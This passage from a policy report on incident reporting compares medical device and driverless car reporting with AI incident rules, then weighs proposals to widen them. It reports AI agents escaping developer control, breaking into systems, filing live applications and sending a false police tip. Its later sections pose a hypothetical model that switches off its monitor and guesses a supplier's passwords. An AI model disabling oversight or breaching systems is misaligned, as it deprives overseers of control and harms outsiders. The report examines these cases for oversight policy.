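Two less well-known exemptions also existed in 2019, one for injuries alleged in lawsuits and one for events recorded in medical societies' patient registries.

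| Route | Events covered | What appears in MAUDE |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative summary reports (ended 2019) | Known serious injuries and malfunctions | Nothing until 2017, then a quarterly total |
| Lawsuit exemption | Injuries alleged in court | One injury report, with the details sent to the FDA |
| Registry exemption | Deaths and injuries in registries | One report for up to hundreds of deaths |
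| Voluntary malfunction summaries (since 2018) | Malfunctions only | A quarterly summary |

A single lawsuit report about pelvic mesh, an implant that supports the pelvic organs, came with a spreadsheet of 1,175 injuries, but a tally of reports would have counted it as one. The FDA created the registry exemption without public notice, and Edwards Lifesciences used it to summarise more than 1,800 deaths of patients with its Sapien 3 heart valve. Makers had a fair argument that, without the exemption, the same death might enter MAUDE, the FDA's database of device reports, several times from different sources.

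Summary reporting seems to have continued after the FDA announced its end in 2019. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a BMJ study, published in November, which found that makers had increasingly relied on summaries and that the FDA had allowed this through unpublished exemptions. Shuren's 2019 statement named one programme that would end and did not mention the lawsuit or registry exemptions. The FDA may therefore have done what it announced, but most readers would have expected it to do more.

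The study also found poor data in the summaries. In 11% of them, the maker wrongly marked the report as covering a single event, so the public count was almost 12,000 events too low. It is harder to say whether the data were poor in the 57% that described an event without identifying a problem with the device or its use, because a patient can be harmed while a device works as intended.

### Deaths filed under other categories

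*Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse* (2021), a study in JAMA Internal Medicine, measured how often filers put a death in the wrong category. The researchers used software to search MAUDE reports from the end of 1991 to April 2020 for phrases such as "patient expired", and found 290,141 reports. Filers had classified 151,145 of these as deaths, which left about 139,000 in other categories or in none.

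The researchers read a random sample of 1,000 reports from outside the death category, along with others chosen by search term. They estimated that 31,552 of the 139,000 reports (23%) described a patient who had died. Filers had therefore put about 17% of all the deaths in the study outside the death category.

An earlier study of the MitraClip, a heart implant, found a similar problem. Filers had classified 97 of 392 patient deaths (about 25%) as injuries or malfunctions, according to Cardiovascular News' *Device deaths are under reported, says research letter*.

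Neither figure measures dishonesty. The researchers found the deaths because the filers had described them in the same reports, which would be odd if they meant to hide them, unless they expected officials to sort by category and never read the text. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, which examined 943 reports on AI-enabled devices, also found the opposite error, in which filers recorded a device death but described the death as unrelated to the device. Carelessness explains errors in both directions better than evasion does.

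Some of the 31,552 reports may not be errors, because a filer could properly report a malfunction if the patient's death clearly had nothing to do with the broken device. But the software could not find deaths that filers left out of the text, so the true number of unrecorded deaths could be higher.

Researchers could do this work only because a death filed under the wrong category still produces a public report, whereas an AI incident that a developer wrongly decides not to report does not.

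### Late reports

Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, checked whether makers met the 30-day deadline. For 4,432,548 reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022, they compared the date the maker said it had learned of the event with the date the FDA got the report.

The study found that makers had "not demonstrably" met the reporting deadline for over 1.2 million reports, as quoted in Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events Were Submitted Past Regulatory* (2025). More than half of those reports had missing or invalid dates, so nobody can tell whether they were late. The journal's press release, BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, overstated the finding by saying that makers had failed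 to submit the 1.2 million reports on time.

That leaves about 600,000 reports that were certainly late by the makers' own dates, or 13.5% of the total.

| Type of event | Reports | Known to be late | Share late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 13,587 | 1,004 | 7.4% |
| Injury | 1,552,268 | 198,051 | 12.8% |
| Malfunction | 2,866,693 | 401,442 | 14.0% |

Makers reported deaths on time more reliably than malfunctions. But among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those on the highest-risk class of device were late, compared with 6.9% of those on the lowest-risk class.

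Everhart and colleagues could not determine why makers reported late. A maker might have withheld a report, or it might have needed time to verify what happened. Verification would reasonably explain a report that arrives on day 40, but about two-thirds of the late reports arrived more than 180 days after the maker learned of the event. Only an unusual investigation would justify that delay, and the rules do not allow late reports for any reason.

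Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports. This suggests a problem particular to those companies, perhaps a deliberate policy or a badly run complaints department, rather than a general habit of stalling. Philips, which recalled more than 15 million breathing machines in 2021, accumulated thousands of reports before notifying the FDA, according to an investigation by the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette and ProPublica cited by MedTech Dive. Everhart and colleagues recommended warning letters and follow-up enforcement, saying that makers might otherwise conclude that the FDA tolerates lateness.

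The study relied on makers to give honest dates. A company that learned of an injury in March but recorded the date as June would have appeared to report on time, so the real share of late reports could be higher than 13.5%.

Cal OES might not be able to make even this rough check on AI developers. SB 53 requires a report to include the date of the critical safety incident, but not the date the developer discovered it, which is when the 15-day reporting period begins. To find out whether a report was late, an official would have to ask the developer.

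## Crash reports by driverless car companies

When a driverless taxi injures someone in San Francisco, its operator may have to report the injury to a federal agency, two state agencies and the city, each with its own questions and deadlines. Car companies have worked under overlapping rules like these for years, so their record shows what can happen when a company describes one event to several authorities.

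### The federal order and California's permits

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) first issued its standing order on crash reports in June 2021. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and Level 2 driver-assistance systems, which can steer and control speed at the same time but need a human to supervise them throughout.

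NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires a company to report certain crashes if the driving system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. The company has five days to report the more serious ones. Earlier versions of the order required some reports within one day. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* notes that the 2025 amendment kept the order's basic structure but eased several duties.

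The reporting period starts when the company has "notice" of a crash, which includes a newspaper story, customer complaint or lawsuit, even if unverified. This trigger is stricter than any in the state AI laws. New York and Illinois let a developer wait until the facts support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. NHTSA publishes most of each crash report, though a company may ask it to withhold the narrative and two other items.

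The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing driverless cars and for deploying them commercially. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Collisions* required a report within 10 days of a collision, but only from companies operating under a testing permit. The state approved new rules on 28 April 2026, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies with deployed vehicles must now send the DMV the full federal crash report by the federal deadline. Robotaxi companies must still meet the California Public Utilities Commission's (CPUC) separate requirements, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

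### How a system's category decides which reports are due

The table shows three crashes in California under the current rules. In each, the system was on and the car was in ordinary commercial or private use.

| Crash | Level 2 driver assistance | Automated driving system |
|---|---|---|
| The car hits a pedestrian | NHTSA within five days | NHTSA and the DMV within five days |
| Nobody is hurt and no airbag opens, but a truck tows the car away | No report | NHTSA and the DMV within five days |
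| The crash causes $3,000 in damage and the car drives away | No report | NHTSA and the DMV by the 15th of the next month |

Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving software, as sold to customers, is Level 2. Tesla therefore reports the first crash to NHTSA and does not report the other two, while a robotaxi company reports all three to both agencies. The rationale is that a human is responsible for driving the Tesla. But the category depends largely on what the manufacturer requires of the driver, so a company can keep its software in the category with lighter reporting requirements by telling drivers to watch the road.

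NHTSA says that some companies wrongly reported Level 2 systems as automated driving systems and others did the reverse. Errors that create extra reporting duties look more like confusion than evasion. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) lists other regulators' reports and media coverage among the evidence the agency may use to decide whether a vehicle counts as autonomous, so a company that described the same software differently to two agencies would risk being found out.

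### What Cruise told each authority

At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that the two companies hired to investigate, gives the most detailed account in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC. More than 100 Cruise employees learned of the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Before the NHTSA meeting, according to notes, a company lawyer thought the dragging was the "biggest issue candidly". The team planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging and wait for questions.

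| Authority | What Cruise told it on 3 October | When it received a copy of the full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | A meeting with a faulty video link, then a written report; neither mentioned the dragging | 3 October |
| California DMV | An email and a meeting; neither mentioned the dragging, and accounts of the video differ | 13 October |
| CPUC | A phone call that did not mention the dragging | 19 October |
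| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | The full video, and confirmation that the car had moved with the woman underneath | They watched it at the meeting |

The city officials got a fuller account because their video played properly and they asked about what they saw.

NHTSA's order required a description of "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise reported the crash on time, but its first written report left out the dragging, the part that reflected worst on its software. A week later, it filed an update saying there was nothing new. It added the dragging on 3 November, after General Motors pressed for a fuller account. Some employees had read the instruction as covering only the collision itself, but Quinn Emanuel rejected that reading. The reading narrowed what a report had to contain, rather than which events had to be reported.

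The DMV never received a collision report that described the crash. Cruise sent the DMV a required accident form, but it covered only insurance information. The state's form that included a written description applied only to cars operating under testing permits, and Cruise's taxi was operating under a deployment permit. As a result, accounts of what the DMV saw depend largely on memory. DMV officials said the video ended when the car first stopped. Several Cruise employees remembered showing the whole video, although the connection kept failing. At a later meeting, a DMV official asked for the nine-camera video shown earlier. This suggests that Cruise had played the right file, but it doesn't establish that officials had been able to see the ending.

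### How the omission came out, and what it cost

The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. Quinn Emanuel's report does not identify that agency, but several already knew. NHTSA had noticed the dragging in the video Cruise sent it, and the three city departments had asked Cruise about it. On 10 October the DMV demanded footage. Cruise first showed officials a different video without the clearest camera angles, and uploaded the full video after they objected.

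The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the car's behaviour was dangerous and that Cruise had hindered the department's oversight by failing to disclose the second movement. Before the department would consider reinstating the permits, Cruise had to hand over everything it had given NHTSA. This would let the DMV compare the two sets of documents.

On the day of the suspension, Cruise's chief executive wrote publicly that the company had proactively shared information with its regulators, including the full video, but the CPUC had received the video only after a formal request. The CPUC ordered Cruise to explain why it should not face sanctions for providing incomplete information and making misleading public comments.

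Cruise paused driverless operations everywhere and recalled 950 driving systems. Smart Cities Dive reported in January 2024 that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating Cruise. In 2024 the company agreed to pay $112,500 in the CPUC case, $1.5 million to NHTSA, and a $500,000 criminal fine. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation.

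That admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude. It had some good evidence, since Cruise sent NHTSA the video within hours, which a company determined to hide the dragging would hardly have done. But the firm did not interview any regulators, and it heard second-hand that employees had been relieved when the DMV didn't ask about the dragging. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) adds in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the firm's clients included General Motors, whose internal discussions the report leaves out. Cruise seems to have been willing to show officials video of the dragging but not to point it out to them.

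### What California's new rule would have changed

If the 2026 rule had been in force, the DMV would have received Cruise's federal report by the federal deadline. The report alone would not have revealed the dragging, because Cruise had left it out there too. Sending one document to two agencies prevents a company from giving them different written accounts, but it also means the agencies can't find omissions by comparing those accounts.

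California's other changes are more relevant here. The California DMV can now demand information after a credible report from another agency, the public or a publicly accessible platform, and can suspend a permit over misleading submissions. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue notices when they see a driverless car break traffic law, which gives the DMV a record from outside the company. Companies must also state when they have had no collisions in a reporting period, so a company cannot hide one without making a false statement.

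The DMV also protected its rule against federal changes. If NHTSA rescinds its order, companies must still report to California under the order's June 2025 version. Under SB 53's deemed-compliance clause, by contrast, Cal OES would have to revoke its designation of a federal standard if that standard became too weak.

### Tesla's late reports

On 19 August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the timing of Tesla's crash reports, according to the agency's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025). Tesla had submitted many reports several months or more after the crashes, although most were due within one or five days of the company receiving notice. It filed many of them in a single batch and others on a rolling basis (NHTSA, 2025). Tesla attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed (Claims Journal, 2025).

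The batch fits this explanation, because a company that fixed a broken data feed would find a backlog and file it all at once. Tesla also submitted the reports itself, with crash dates that made the delays obvious. Even so, it is unclear whether the reports were legally late, because the deadline runs from when Tesla had notice of a crash, not from the crash itself. If a faulty part in the car never transmitted the data, Tesla may not have had notice until it found the problem. If the data reached Tesla's computers but its software failed to flag the crash, NHTSA could argue that Tesla had notice when the data arrived, because the order's current definition covers information received "in any form". An AI developer that collects logs but doesn't read them would face a similar argument over when it "learned" of an incident.

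In its *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter dated 25 September, NHTSA listed 123 reports and asked when Tesla first received notice of each crash. It also asked about system outages, faulty communication modules, and customer claims of crashes that Tesla might not have reported. In a revised letter on 10 October, NHTSA dropped its demand for a full list of unreported crashes from customer claims. It asked instead how Tesla handles such claims, and why the company had not reported a crash that killed four people and was covered in The Independent. Tesla may have a good reason, for instance that its software was off in the 30 seconds before impact.

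NHTSA gave Tesla until 21 November 2025 to reply. At that stage it described the delays only as potential and had not found that Tesla broke the order. Fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day, so a single report 30 days late could cost a company about $836,000, close to California's maximum fine for failing to report a critical safety incident.

### Can authorities check AI incident reports in the same way?

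State agencies can, to some extent, learn from one another about incidents that a developer has not reported to them. State AI reports are confidential, but the DMV learned of the dragging from another agency, not from a public database. New York's office could likewise alert Cal OES to an incident that a developer had reported only in New York. Because the three states share a definition, Cal OES would have good reason to ask why the developer had not reported it in California too. SB 53 also lets Cal OES pass reports to the federal government and to other Californian agencies. But none of the state laws requires officials to compare reports.

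Comparing these reports with those filed in the EU would be less conclusive because the EU defines incidents differently, but the facts should still match. If a developer told the AI Office that a model had falsified its logs but told Cal OES that the same event was an ordinary malfunction, the contradiction would be as revealing as the one in the Cruise case.

The larger obstacle is that AI incidents often have no independent witnesses. Police and firefighters responded to the Cruise crash, and NHTSA could check Tesla's reports against a newspaper story and customer complaints. But when a model deceives its developer on the developer's own computers, every authority depends on that company for information. If the company gives them all the same incomplete account, or decides that it need not report the event to any of them, they won't discover what is missing by comparing their files.

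Public access to incident reports would help expose some missing reports. Anyone can search NHTSA's data for a known crash and ask why it is missing, but outsiders can't do the same for AI incidents if the reports are confidential.

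## What a developer gains and risks by not reporting

When every authority depends on the developer for its facts, whether an incident gets reported depends largely on what the developer expects to gain or lose by staying silent. Fines give it a strong reason to report to the European Union but only a weak one to report to California.

### When reporting costs less than silence

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, modelled people who have caused harm and can either admit it or wait to see whether the authorities find out. The choice depends on three quantities:

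- r, the penalty for someone who reports;
- p, the chance that the authorities examine someone who stays silent;
- s, the penalty if an examination reveals the harm.

A person who cares only about the average cost reports if the cost of reporting, r, is no greater than the average cost of not reporting, p × s. If s is $100,000 and p is 30%, that person reports if doing so costs no more than $30,000.

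The quantities need some adjustment for AI incidents. The state laws fine a developer for failing to report an incident, not for having one, so r is the other consequences of a report, such as legal fees, officials' questions and lawsuits. A report might also reveal that a large developer broke its own published safety framework, which is a separate violation under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. The chance that the developer is found in breach is p, and the fine is s.

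Take an invented developer with $10 billion in annual turnover that sees a 20% chance of such a finding.

| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $300 million (3% of turnover) |
| Expected fine at a 20% chance | $200,000 | $60 million |
| Expected fine at a 5% chance | $50,000 | $15 million |

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody knows the real chance of a finding, and an actual fine could be far below the maximum.

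Suppose a report would cost the developer $5 million in total. It would report to the EU, where not reporting has an expected cost of $60 million, but not to California, where even a certain fine would cost it only $1 million. Better detection would therefore not lead it to report to California unless reporting became cheaper or the fine rose.

But the two decisions are linked. After reporting to the AI Office, the developer has already assembled the facts and paid the lawyers, so a second report to Cal OES might cost only another $100,000. That is less than the $200,000 it could expect to lose by staying silent, so the threat of the EU fine would indirectly lead it to report to California too.

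A developer risks both the EU and state fines only if both places require a report. The EU definition does not list deception that harms nobody, so a developer whose model secretly tampered with its logs, without harming anyone, faces no EU fine for not reporting it. The state fine alone then has to exceed the whole cost of reporting, and in this example it can't.

### How a vague definition changes the odds

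The 20% in the example is the product of two chances, for instance a 25% chance that an authority learns of the incident and an 80% chance that it can then establish a breach. If the duty to report depends on whether a model's deception showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", the developer's lawyers can argue that it didn't, which could lower the second chance to 20%. The combined chance would then fall to 5%, reducing the expected fine to $50,000 in California and, under an equally vague EU rule, to $15 million in the EU.

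Kaplow and Shavell treat mistakes by examiners in the same way. If examiners wrongly clear a guilty person with probability q₀, the expected penalty for silence is p(1 − q₀)s. A court that accepts a developer's narrow reading also lowers the developer's expected penalty, though the court may be right.

Vagueness can also produce more reports. The model allows for examiners who wrongly find against an innocent person, and a cautious company will take that risk into account. Suppose an event falls just outside the EU definition, but the developer sees a 2.5% chance that the Commission will fine it anyway. The expected fine is $7.5 million, more than the $5 million cost of reporting, so the developer reports. In California, the same chance would mean an expected fine of $25,000, and the developer would not report. US listed companies that disclosed cyberattacks before judging them material may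 have reasoned the same way.

A weak reporting rule may affect how carefully a company behaves. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) models how AI vendors decide how much to spend on reducing risks. In the model, mandatory reporting raises this spending only to the extent that incidents reach the regulator in a form it can act on and expose the vendor to enforcement. A reporting duty with a narrow scope or weak follow-up therefore does little to increase it.

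### Who else might find out

The developer's estimate of p depends mostly on who else knows about the incident. The victim is the most obvious threat to concealment, because if the victim discovers the incident first, as Hugging Face did, the developer can hardly plan to hide it.

Outside researchers can also find incidents that no victim has complained about. *Deviant Machines* (2026) describes how a dataset from the research group Transluce moved the earliest known activity by stray agents from May 2026 back to March, and possibly to November 2025. A developer can't be sure what such searches will reveal.

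One discovered incident can lead investigators to others. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The complaint is one side's account, and OpenAI may have told some authorities about the undisclosed incidents in confidence. Many of the 80 were probably too minor to be reportable. Still, the figures suggest that a company that keeps quiet about many incidents risks scrutiny over all of them once a single one prompts a subpoena.

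A report filed in one place can have a similar effect because officials may share it, including with the legislature and the governor in California, as Goodwin notes. This encourages a developer that reports at all to report everywhere. It could also discourage the first report, if the developer would rather tell no authority than explain itself to all of them. Staying silent looks foolish for an event that EU rules cover, since the fine can reach $300 million, but less so for one that only state rules cover.

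Other lawsuits could cost a developer in California well over the $1 million fine. Xinhua reports that the state is seeking $2,500 from each OpenAI defendant for every proven violation of its Unfair Competition Law. The total would depend on how the court counted violations. But these claims concern unsafe testing and misleading promises, so a prompt incident report might not have prevented them.

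### Employees who know about a missing report

Employees are the best check on an incident that stays inside the company. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California protects any employee who tells a government agency about a missing incident report, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. That standard helps when the definition is vague, because the employee doesn't have to be right about what "materially" means.

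The San Francisco Public Press describes a much smaller protected group, limited to employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments in September 2025 added that limit, but it mainly affects warnings about dangers that break no law. LawAI's reading seems better when a developer fails to file a required report, because the state's general whistleblower law already covers any employee who reports a legal violation.

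The protection also excludes contractors, although AI companies often use them to attack and evaluate models before release, work in which they might see a model deceive its developer. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, although an employee can also sue for damages and ask a court to stop the retaliation. The San Francisco Public Press points out that SB 53 does not mention loss of equity as a penalty. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate committee in 2024 that departing employees stood to lose all their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company.

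Commentators disagree about how much California's law will help. Luskin's *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025) criticises the law's protections but credits it with requiring notices of employees' rights and a secure channel for raising concerns. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* considers California's protection the best any state offers, but predicts that people will stay silent because few can afford to lose their livelihoods. LawAI notes that New York's general law covers contractors, which makes it broader than California's in at least one respect.

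An employee also has to know that the company filed nothing, which is hard when reports are confidential. LawAI suggests this gives developers a reason to tell staff when they have reported an urgent incident, so that nobody goes to the attorney general unnecessarily. If that became normal practice, employees would notice when no such announcement followed an incident.

### What a report can cost

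Companies can reasonably expect lawyers to use their incident reports against them. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites OpenAI's October disclosure about disabled monitoring, as Boone notes. It also treats OpenAI's claim that it learned of the attack only from Hugging Face as evidence of "alarming gaps" in the company's security and monitoring.

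The exemption from public records requests solves only part of this problem. The attorney general can still see a report, and a private plaintiff may still be able to demand the company's own copy in a lawsuit.

Fear of litigation may keep a company from finding out what happened. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of AI insurance, argues that insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers and bury forensic findings that could become evidence of negligence. It says there is evidence of this in cyber insurance and no reason to think AI will be different. An AI developer that chose not to investigate could also avoid triggering the deadline for reporting an incident.

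Reporting may also expose trade secrets. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) warns that fear of exposing intellectual property can lead to under-reporting, but gives European aviation as a counterexample. Airlines and their staff there must report certain safety events under rules that remove identifying details and limit punishment. The risks of reporting therefore depend partly on the rules legislators write.

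Reporting also invites questions. The European Commission sent Anthropic a formal request for information despite the company's advance notice, though Anthropic would probably have faced questions anyway once its intrusions became public. A developer with a purely internal incident might reasonably expect questions only if it reported the incident.

### When two supervisors apply the same rule

A developer's expected penalty also depends on how strictly officials apply the law, and US banking offers good evidence of how this varies. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2013), Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues studied state-chartered banks from 1996 to 2010. State and federal examiners took turns inspecting the same banks every 12 or 18 months and rated each one from 1 (best) to 5. The law set the schedule, so banks could not choose their examiners, and any systematic difference between a bank's state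 and federal ratings probably came from the examiners.

Federal examiners were much tougher than state examiners. They made 62% of all downgrades, 69% of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse, and only 45% of upgrades. State examiners were more lenient when local unemployment was high and when their agencies spent less on training. The researchers found no evidence that examiners went easy on future employers.

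State regulators disputed some of the data behind the findings and complained that two of the four researchers worked in the Federal Reserve system, one of the federal supervisors in the comparison, according to a press article reposted as *Sumit Agarwal*. The objection about bias is fair to raise, but it doesn't explain how a fixed rotation would produce such a large gap.

The study is better evidence about leniency than about reporting. Bank examiners visit banks and read their loan files whether or not the banks have admitted a problem, while Cal OES mostly relies on developers to report incidents themselves. The study's closest finding on self-reporting is that banks reported more bad loans in the periods after federal inspections. Even that may be because examiners forced banks to recognise losses, rather than because banks became more candid.

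The study suggests that identical definitions in California, New York and Illinois won't guarantee identical treatment. If concern for the local economy matters here too, California might be the most lenient of the three, because it has the most to lose from upsetting AI companies. However, its attorney general's lawsuit against OpenAI is evidence against this.

There is also some evidence that banks choose their supervisors. Agarwal and colleagues cite Countrywide, a mortgage lender that moved to a different federal supervisor in 2007 by changing its legal form, after one of its regulators had increased scrutiny of its property appraisals. They also found that more banks opened in, or moved to, states with relatively soft regulators, though this is only a correlation. An AI developer would have a comparable choice only if a state accepted a federal substitute.

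### Will developers report broadly?

The best argument that developers will report is that one leak or subpoena can expose years of undisclosed incidents. A large developer runs huge numbers of agents, and many employees can see what those agents do. If some of the incidents were reportable in the EU, the possible fines are far larger than the expense of writing to a few offices. Concealment can also do more damage than any fine, as Cruise found when it lost its driverless permits in California. A company that expects to deal with the same officials for years has reason to report doubtful cases as well as clear ones.

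The best argument that developers won't report incidents rests on what they know and officials don't. Kaplow and Shavell observe that some people stay silent because they know they are unlikely to be caught. A developer usually knows whether an incident left traces outside its computers, so it can report the visible incidents and earn a reputation for candour without reporting the rest. For the unreported incidents, the state fine is small and the definition is easy to contest. *Deviant Machines* interprets California's definition as excluding nearly every incident the paper discusses. If that is right, staying silent about those incidents would be legal.

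A legal duty to report may not be enough to make developers do it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of adverse vaccine reactions. It suggests that reporting works better when those who report share an interest in the results. AI developers benefit little from the information the state systems collect, because they can't read one another's reports.

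Some incidents will go unreported because nobody at the company has noticed them. *Deviant Machines* notes that Anthropic's first search of its records missed one of its four intrusions, and that its after-the-fact monitoring does not cover all internal use. Larger fines or braver employees would not produce reports of incidents that remain unnoticed.

On balance, the first argument is more convincing for break-ins and other harm to outsiders, and the second for deception by models inside the company. Employees are the people most likely to expose those internal cases, but the contractors who test models for deception have the least protection if they speak up.

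## Proposals to widen and align the reporting rules

The biggest gaps in the present rules concern events that hurt nobody. Since August 2026, OpenAI, outside researchers, federal agencies and California's governor have all proposed ways to get more of these events reported. A hypothetical event shows how far each proposal would go.

At noon on Monday 7 June 2027, an engineer at a large frontier developer finds in the logs of a coding test that an unreleased model switched off the software monitoring it and spent an hour guessing passwords on a supplier's server. Every guess failed, and the model did not try to hide its actions.

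Under today's rules the developer probably doesn't have to tell anyone. The state laws count a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and this model deceived nobody. In the EU the event is at most a near miss, which the Code of Practice doesn't require a company to report on its own.

### What OpenAI asked California to change

OpenAI called for amendments to SB 53 on 21 August. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes it as the first major AI lab to do so, though the chief executive of Hugging Face had called for mandatory disclosure of such hacks 18 days earlier. Nathan Calvin, who has tracked OpenAI's lobbying on the bill, called its claim to have supported SB 53 "a little funny". But he welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers.

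Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes a post in which OpenAI proposes that developers monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This seems to cover guessing a supplier's passwords, so the developer in the example would have to monitor for it. But the quoted passage doesn't include a request that developers report such conduct to anyone.

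Monitoring would still affect how early a report arrives. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. A 72-hour deadline that runs from discovery would have shortened only the few days between detecting the tip and telling the police.

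OpenAI's other proposal does require disclosure. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote on 9 September that a developer should give "prompt written notice to affected parties" after certain security incidents. This would apply when a model, during development or evaluation, got around another organisation's security controls without authorisation and "materially" accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information.

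The developer in the example would not have to notify anyone, because the passwords did not work. If the model had got in and copied contracts, the developer would have to notify the supplier but not any authority, and "prompt" notice could mean two days or two weeks.

The wording also leaves out several incidents from 2026. OpenAI's agents didn't need to break into the German wiki, because anyone could edit it. They did get around OpenAI's own restrictions, but the proposal covers only another organisation's controls. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form and instead filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The form was public, so there was probably no security control to get around. The proposal might also exclude an agent doing ordinary work inside the company, since it is not being developed or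 evaluated. Hugging Face would have been entitled to a notice, but it had already found the intruders and would have learned only whose they were.

Lehane also supported federal reporting of "other serious AI incidents" and said OpenAI was still working out which ones. The narrow wording may therefore be a first step, although it covers the kind of incident the victim is likely to discover anyway.

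### OpenAI's disclosure framework

On 16 September, OpenAI published the company framework it had promised after the wiki story. Lehane had described it a week earlier as still in development. The framework is voluntary and covers how the company tracks, investigates and discloses misalignment. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a new process for reporting safety issues internally, which could help senior staff learn sooner about an episode like the wiki takeover.

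OpenAI might well publish the event in the example, since a model that switches off its own monitor is a clear case of misalignment, but it would have no legal deadline for doing so. The six reports released with the framework covered behaviour from the previous six months. Such reports are useful for research but too slow to serve as warnings.

OpenAI's voluntary framework covers cases that the European rules miss. The Next Web points out that the EU's code has the same gap as OpenAI's old practice, because misalignment that causes no security incident and no measurable harm fits none of the code's categories. But OpenAI can change its framework at any time, and other developers don't have to adopt one.

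### Mandatory reports of near misses

Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents. GovAI wants existing regimes to require reports of near misses and to cover what models do during training, evaluation and internal use. Unlike a single accident, a run of near misses can show officials which safeguards keep almost failing, while there is still time to repair them.

Under GovAI's proposal, the developer in the example would very likely have to report, depending on how a legislature defined a near miss. GovAI also wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. At present, the supplier might see an hour of failed logins without knowing whose model was responsible.

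Federal agencies have already written a definition that reporting rules could use. In October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents. Hoefer explains that the guidance uses the term "super intelligence control incident" for cases where an agent, without instructions, does something significant that weakens its operator's policies, controls or security measures. The term applies whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. A control near miss is an event that falls short of such an incident but creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

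By that definition, the example is more than a near miss. The model switched off its monitor without being told to, which compromised a control whether or not the passwords worked. The definition also avoids the two questions that made the Hugging Face case hard to classify in California: whether the agents meant to deceive OpenAI, and whether the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. There will be disputes over what counts as "significant", but probably fewer than over those two questions.

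Oddly, the definition excludes events caused primarily by an outsider's instructions, such as text on a web page that tricks the agent. If the model had switched off its monitor because of instructions on a web page, the result would have been the same, but the event would not have counted as a control incident.

The guidance sets up voluntary channels for sharing information with the three agencies. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, however, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing a process.

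A state would have more reason to accept the October guidance as a designated federal standard than the June framework on access to models, because the guidance is a public document about incidents. But as Hoefer describes it, the guidance's definition of a control incident wouldn't cover a person who stole a model's weights and used them to hurt someone, which is the first item on the states' list. Cal OES would have to overlook that gap to call the guidance substantially equivalent.

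### California's recommendations of November 2026

On 18 September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law. *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026), a CalMatters story in Lost Coast Outpost, reports that he asked how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" such as the recent hacks.

Two months later, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) listed expanded incident reporting, independent testing and a state power to order an emergency shutdown among the recommendations. The announcement doesn't specify which incidents would be added. If California dropped the injury requirement from its loss-of-control category, the developer in the example would probably have to report to Cal OES.

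The table applies the proposals to the blocked attempt and to a worse version in which the model gets in and copies the supplier's contracts. It assumes that state deadlines stay the same.

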